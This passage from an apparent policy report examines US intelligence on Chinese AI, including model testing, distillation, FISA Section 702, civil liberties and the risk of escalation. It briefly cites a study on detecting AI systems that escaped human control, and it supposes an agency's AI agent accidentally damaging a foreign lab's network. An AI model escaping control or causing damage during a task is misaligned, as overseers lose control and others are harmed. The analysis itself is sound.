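In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which fell short of GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks that a model completes on its own over many steps. The model was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, so a tester who used only English would have missed most of the censorship.

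CAISI's first evaluation, in September 2025, found that several DeepSeek models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST published it with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The Commerce Department promotes American AI, so it has an interest in that message. CAISI has since also reported Chinese advances, and its scores deserve more trust than the statements published with them.

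### Distillation and the meaning of a high score

A high score shows what a model can do, but distillation makes it hard to tell where the ability came from. The origin makes no difference to a hacker who downloads the model, but it matters a great deal to a forecaster, because a developer that depends on copying American models should fall behind once American companies block its accounts. Ahmed's forecast relies partly on this reasoning. A wider gap between American and foreign models would not prove the reasoning right, since tighter chip controls could have the same effect.

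Distillation can also distort estimates of computing power. A developer can build a strong model with less computing by training it on answers from an American company's model. An analyst who sees the result might wrongly conclude that the developer has thousands of smuggled chips.

The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory on distillation (training one model on another's answers) in September 2026, and House committees followed with a joint report in November. American companies can often show that a foreign developer copied their models' answers, as Anthropic did, but showing how much the copying helped is much harder. An analyst would need the developer's own comparison of models trained with and without the copied answers, which only a human source or an intercept is likely to provide.

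Distillation is also an ordinary technique that developers use on their own models, as DeepSeek did with R1 and V3. Signs that a model learned from another model's outputs are therefore not enough to show that its developer took those outputs from an American company.

### Unreleased models and secret projects

Outsiders who want to learn about a model kept in-house depend on people who have seen it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that data centers involve many people, from AI researchers to the technicians who maintain the cooling. Any of them could become a source, but while a technician could report that a new data hall had opened, only a researcher could say how well the model trained there performs. Even a genuine intercept can mislead if it records an executive exaggerating to investors or ministers.

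Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of several ways to detect secret AI projects. They rated human sources, satellite images and financial intelligence "High", and estimated that it would take less than a year to put them in place. "High" means that a method faces no major technological obstacle, not that it will probably find a project. Scher and Thiergart also assumed political will like that in the United States after 9/11, and had low confidence in most of their ratings. They thought that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, and recommended tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centers.

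In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) is more pessimistic about detecting research. He thinks covert AI research is harder to find than past weapons programs were, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. He cites a finding that developers made about half of the algorithmic innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Satellites cannot detect so few chips, but many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers must test the promising ones on far more hardware. Collectors have a better chance of detecting the research at that stage, which may still be months before release.

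Human sources could help detect AI work at any scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that whistleblower programs could be effective even if a developer split its work among small clusters. But a Chinese engineer who talks to the CIA risks execution and lacks the legal protection that a whistleblower would have under a treaty. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have relevant skills, which gives recruiters a manageable list. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people may know what a laboratory is doing.

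Open sources are least useful here. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders could detect AI systems that had escaped human control. They concluded that open-source intelligence is "complementary, not primary", partly because many of the most revealing traces, such as internal logs, are proprietary. An analyst watching a Chinese laboratory has the same problem, although the study was not about foreign AI programs.

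### The Soviet bomb in 1949

American intelligence agencies misjudged when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, even though the question was among their highest priorities in the late 1940s. In July 1949 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and that mid-1953 was the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft collected radioactive debris over the North Pacific a few days later, but a CIA memorandum of 20 September still gave 1953 as the most probable date. President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

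The analysts had relied heavily on estimates of Soviet uranium supplies, and they did not know how much Soviet spies had learned from the American bomb program. Someone who predicts China's progress mainly from its chip supply could similarly miss a more efficient training method or successful copying. The United States learned of the Soviet bomb within weeks because a nuclear test scatters debris that an aircraft can collect, but a company can finish training a powerful model without leaving any such evidence.

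### Limits inside the government

Testing a Chinese model well takes engineers who know, for example, that the prompt format can change its mathematics score. The agencies compete for them with AI companies that pay far more, and new recruits often wait months for a security clearance. Applicants with relatives in China, who are among the most likely to read Chinese well, may wait longer. The shortage that Hannas and Chang described will therefore be hard to fix with money alone.

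Open-source intelligence also has low standing in the agencies, even though a 2024 strategy from the DNI's office and the CIA made it a priority. A secret intercept usually gets more attention than a Chinese job advertisement, even when the advertisement is more informative. Analysts who work mainly on classified networks may find it awkward to download and run a Chinese model, though a graduate student can do it in an afternoon.

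Findings on AI models go out of date quickly. NIST (2026) released the assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after the model came out and one day after Moonshot released the stronger Kimi K3. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese model release, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of its report, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

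Fast assessments are less thorough, however. The British and American testers published their findings on Kimi K3 within a week, but had run only a small set of cyber tests. A brief warning after three days and a full assessment after a month would probably serve officials better than either one alone.

More formal products take even longer. The proposed National Intelligence Estimate would be allowed 180 days. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 59 days apart, and at that pace one Chinese company could release three new models before the deadline.

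## Civil liberties and the risk of escalation

Collection aimed at Chinese laboratories also picks up information about Americans who deal with them, and China may mistake it for preparation to attack. Few critics have addressed NSPM-11's order to collect intelligence on foreign AI. The privacy group EPIC criticized the memorandum four days after Trump signed it, but its criticism concerned the agencies' own use of AI. Most of the other concerns come from older disputes about surveillance and espionage, and applying them to collection on foreign AI is an inference.

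### Americans who write to foreign laboratories

Suppose a graduate student in Ohio finds a bug in an open-weight model and emails an engineer at DeepSeek about it. If the engineer uses an American email service and an agency has targeted his address, her message goes into a government database even though she is not a target.

The legal basis for this is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which the Congressional Research Service describes in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Attorney General and the DNI write a certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets and handle what they collect. Once a special court approves the certification, the government can order American communications companies for up to a year to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target.

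Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lapsed on 12 June 2026, a week after Trump signed NSPM-11, but existing orders stay in force until they expire. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reportedly approved the latest certification in March. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The court's order is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers employees of private AI companies.

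After that date, unless Congress acts, agencies will generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They could probably show this for a researcher at a Chinese military institute, but much less easily for an engineer at a private company such as Moonshot. The lapse could therefore hurt collection on commercial AI laboratories more than collection on Chinese ministries.

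Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds wants to renew Section 702 through the annual defense bill before the new Congress takes office. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supports renewal and expects "a very different 702" if Congress waits until next year. In *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asks congressional leaders to keep renewal out of the bill. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November.

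Agencies can also collect under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and which governs most interception abroad. No court approves the targets, and Congress does not have to renew the order. Engineers at Chinese laboratories probably do most of their work on Chinese services, whose data American companies cannot hand over. Much of the interception would therefore fall under this order. It could also pick up an American's email to a laboratory.

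The government had 349,823 targets across all subjects under Section 702 in 2025. Himes points out in a fact sheet that the program captures information on an American only if a target is talking to or about that person. But AI research is unusually open. Engineers in China and America write papers together and fix each other's code, so a single target could have hundreds of American contacts.

### Searching for Americans

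The sharpest dispute is over searches of data already collected. The FBI can search the Section 702 database for an American's name or email address without a warrant. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, reports that the FBI made 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The DNI's office described the latest rise as slight, though it was 34 percent. Goitein (2026), in congressional testimony published by the Brennan Center, said the true number may be much higher because the FBI has failed to track all its searches. None of these figures show how many searches concerned AI.

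In February 2025 a federal district court became the first to hold that the government generally needs a warrant for such a search. The case was still on appeal in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues instead that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authorities. The surveillance court has agreed with this position four times.

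A warrant rule would protect the student in Ohio well, because the FBI would have no probable cause to suspect her of anything. It would hardly affect intelligence on the laboratory, since agencies could still read the engineer's messages and search for his name. The rule would mainly hinder counterintelligence, for example when the FBI wants to know whether an American engineer is passing secrets to China but does not yet have enough evidence for a warrant.

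### How far the safeguards reach

Minimization rules limit how long agencies can keep information about US persons and who they can share it with. In reports, analysts normally replace an American's name with a phrase such as "US person 1". But agencies may keep information that has foreign intelligence value. A message about how a Chinese model works could easily qualify, so the rules protect an American's messages about AI less than messages about family.

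Officials who read an intelligence report can ask for a name hidden in it, a process known as unmasking. Section 602 of the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would write into law an existing policy that requires each agency to have procedures for such requests.

The bill's other limits on domestic intelligence would barely affect collection on foreign AI. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), section 506 would ban only the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting information on US persons. It would not restrict the CIA and the NSA, which would do most of the collection on Chinese laboratories. Section 609 would restrict the legal definition of intelligence to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, which would still include spying on a Chinese AI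 company, even if that also collects Americans' messages.

The civil-liberties clause in NSPM-11 is even weaker. It tells agencies not to use American AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which other laws already forbid. It covers how agencies use AI rather than what they collect, and the memorandum states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court.

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that Trump revoked a Biden-era framework that banned some uses of AI and required extra scrutiny of others. It does not mention that Trump also ordered a replacement policy on AI governance within 90 days. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens. For example, a Chinese researcher with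 a green card is a US person under surveillance law. A presidential memorandum cannot change that, but an official who relied on its wording might wrongly treat her as unprotected.

Congressional oversight is supposed to catch such errors in secret programs. Senators Heinrich and Wyden voted against the intelligence bill in committee partly because the majority had prevented debate on certain classified activities. They could not describe the activities publicly, so outsiders cannot know whether any involve AI.

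### Company records and purchased data

American AI companies hold records that US intelligence agencies would want. Messaging apps such as Signal can encrypt conversations so that the company cannot read them, but a chatbot has to process a user's words to answer them, so its developer can usually read and store them. If an engineer at a Chinese laboratory asks an American chatbot to debug training code, the conversation might reveal more than an intercepted email would.

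The government may be able to demand such conversations. Goitein testified that a 2024 law let it compel a "dizzying range" of American companies and organizations to help with Section 702 surveillance. She did not mention AI developers in that passage, but a company that stores messages from foreigners seems likely to be among them.

Companies may also volunteer information. The Senate Intelligence Committee directed two counterintelligence officials to ask AI companies for voluntary reports on foreign attempts to misuse, steal or sabotage their systems. Anthropic's evidence on distillation is the kind of information the committee wants. Federal law lets customers sue communications providers that improperly disclose their messages or records, but it is less clear how the law applies to chatbots. The larger risk is that a company mistakenly reports a legitimate user. An American researcher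 who sends a model thousands of test questions through a foreign server might look much like a Chinese company copying it.

Agencies can also buy data from brokers without a court order. Location records could show which phones are at a Chinese laboratory during the day and which of them are later at a conference in San Francisco. Some of those phones would belong to Americans. The groups that oppose renewing Section 702 in the defense bill want Congress to stop agencies from buying Americans' data this way.

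In May, the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 9 to 8 to reject Senator Wyden's amendment to stop intelligence contractors from collecting and selling certain location data. Wyden said he wanted to keep data brokers from exposing the whereabouts of intelligence officers. The amendment was a counterintelligence measure and would still have let agencies buy data on other people.

### Suspicion of Chinese researchers

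At a House hearing on 25 June 2026, some witnesses and lawmakers warned that broad measures against students and researchers of Chinese descent would undermine American security. John Yang, who heads Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). The hearing was about Chinese espionage in the United States, and Yang was not criticizing American collection abroad.

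His warning applies to that collection because agencies would compile lists of who works at Chinese laboratories and whom they know. Harrigan's amendment would create a database that includes key people in Chinese military AI programs. Many Chinese-born researchers in the United States studied with people who now work at Chinese AI companies, so a search for links to those companies would flag many innocent people.

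Information that intelligence agencies collect about people could affect their careers. NSPM-11 allows agencies to help AI companies vet their staff, and the Senate committee ordered an audit of how intelligence agencies support the vetting of Chinese applicants for student and research visas. A company that received a vague warning about an applicant would probably hire someone else, and the applicant might never learn why.

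The Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018, is a discouraging precedent. Prosecutors charged academics over undisclosed ties to China, and several of the cases collapsed. The department ended the program in 2022, acknowledging that it had created a perception of bias. The threat was real, as Linwei Ding's conviction has since confirmed, but suspicion may also directly hurt intelligence work by deterring the Chinese-speaking engineers whom the agencies already struggle to hire.

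### CAISI as a tester and an intelligence partner

American developers voluntarily let CAISI test their models, sometimes before release. They may share less if they expect the intelligence agencies to see their technical details. Foreign customers might also wonder whether CAISI's access to an American model helps the US government spy on them. This worry is an inference from the Action Plan, which named CAISI as a partner in intelligence on foreign AI, but NSPM-11 gave CAISI no such role.

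A government AI institute can work with intelligence agencies without necessarily driving companies away. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the advisory board of the task force that became UK AISI, and leading American companies have still given the institute access to their models. These companies sell to the Pentagon and want help against Chinese hackers, so many may welcome the connection.

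CAISI's work on Chinese open-weight models creates little conflict because it needs no help from the developer. A comparison between a Chinese model and an unreleased American one creates more conflict, because it would be useful to intelligence analysts but would rely on what the American company showed CAISI in confidence. CAISI could reduce the problem by agreeing with each company in advance which results it may pass on.

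The Senate bill would bring intelligence agencies closer to CAISI's work. Section 606 would set up an intelligence community counterintelligence office inside the Commerce Department, and Wyden called this office "wrongheaded and unnecessary". Section 704 would have the NSA's AI Security Center offer researchers a test-bed for AI security, including tests of models before release. If both sections became law, companies would find it harder to tell CAISI's civilian testing from intelligence work.

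### When spying looks like an attack

The risk of escalation comes mainly from breaking into a laboratory's computers, which is also one of the few ways to learn about an unreleased model. Satellite photographs and tests of released models are unlikely to provoke anyone.

An intruder who can read a laboratory's training logs may also be able to delete the model or quietly corrupt its training data. Spies and saboteurs often use the same software to get in, and differ in what they do next. Security staff who discover the intrusion cannot see the intruder's orders, so they cannot safely assume that he only wanted to gather information. The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls this the cybersecurity dilemma. He was writing about hacking between states in general, but his argument applies well to AI laboratories.

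Defenders can sometimes infer the purpose of an intrusion from its target. When Chinese hackers got into American water and power systems, US officials concluded that they were preparing for sabotage, partly because such systems contain few secrets worth stealing. An AI laboratory is worth both spying on and sabotaging, so defenders could not infer the purpose of an intrusion there in the same way.

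China could respond by hardening the laboratory's defenses, and the United States would lose its source. It could move the most advanced work to a secret military site, where American analysts would know even less about it. Or it could retaliate, perhaps by damaging an American laboratory's systems, and Washington would then have to decide whether that was an attack. Retaliation is the least likely of these. The two countries have discovered each other's spies and hackers many times, and have usually responded with arrests, expulsions, indictments and better security. But in that period, neither government thought that a single company's computers might determine the balance of power.

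*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, explicitly links spying to sabotage. They argue that a state on the verge of dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its project, and that this threat would deter all sides from seeking dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Espionage comes first, because a state has to know how far a rival has got and what to hit, so a laboratory that discovered a spy would be right to see the spying as preparation for sabotage.

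Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that such an arrangement would be stable. It would require security at AI projects strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. They think visibility into these projects is probably high today, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. They rate the risk of war as high, though they credit the arrangement with slowing AI development without requiring much cooperation. They are not neutral judges, since they favor an international halt to frontier development.

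A false alarm could be especially dangerous under this strategy. If an American agency wrongly reported that a Chinese laboratory was about to build a decisive system, the president would be under pressure to act before it was finished. Chinese leaders would face the same pressure if their spies made the same mistake about an American company.

Neither the Action Plan nor the public text of NSPM-11 proposes sabotage. Chinese officials might still reasonably prepare for it, because *Superintelligence Strategy*, co-written by a former Google chief executive, discusses sabotaging rival AI programs, and because they cannot read NSPM-11's classified annex.

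Section 613 of the Senate intelligence bill would bar intelligence agencies from supporting offensive hacking by private groups that act without government authority, so an American AI company could not use secret intelligence to hack a Chinese firm that had copied its models. Section 707 would have the agencies' research arm study how their use of AI could contribute to inadvertent escalation. That study would not be about spying on foreign AI, but the subjects would overlap if an agency sent an AI agent into a foreign laboratory's network and it accidentally damaged something.

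### The missile gap

Wrong intelligence can also speed up a race without provoking anyone. In the late 1950s, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, US estimates allowed for hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest figures. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961 a new estimate, based largely on satellite photographs, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers.

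Better collection corrected the error but did not stop the buildup, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Secrecy had also slowed the correction. President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he could not cite the secret flights publicly.

The flights also did diplomatic damage. The Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later. Satellites then supplied better photographs and caused much less friction.

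AI estimates could go wrong in a similar way. American companies that want lighter regulation and agencies that want larger budgets both gain if China seems close. An exaggerated estimate might persuade officials to let a company skip safety tests. Published assessments such as CAISI's help prevent this because outsiders can check them, at least for released models. But even an accurate estimate would probably speed up the race if it showed that a Chinese laboratory was about to overtake the American leaders.

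### Monitoring as a support for agreements

Governments that know little about a rival tend to plan for the worst, so good intelligence can make restraint easier. It can also make agreements possible. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START allowed each side to use its own monitoring technology, mainly satellites, and forbade interference with it.

China and the United States could treat satellite images of data centers in the same way. They are unlikely to treat hacking into laboratories that way, because a spy who can inspect a model may also be able to steal it. To check what happens inside laboratories, they would need inspectors or technical methods that both accept.

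SALT I limited missile launchers rather than warheads because satellites could count launchers. An AI agreement that relied on satellites would similarly have to limit large data centers and chip factories and leave small-scale research unchecked.
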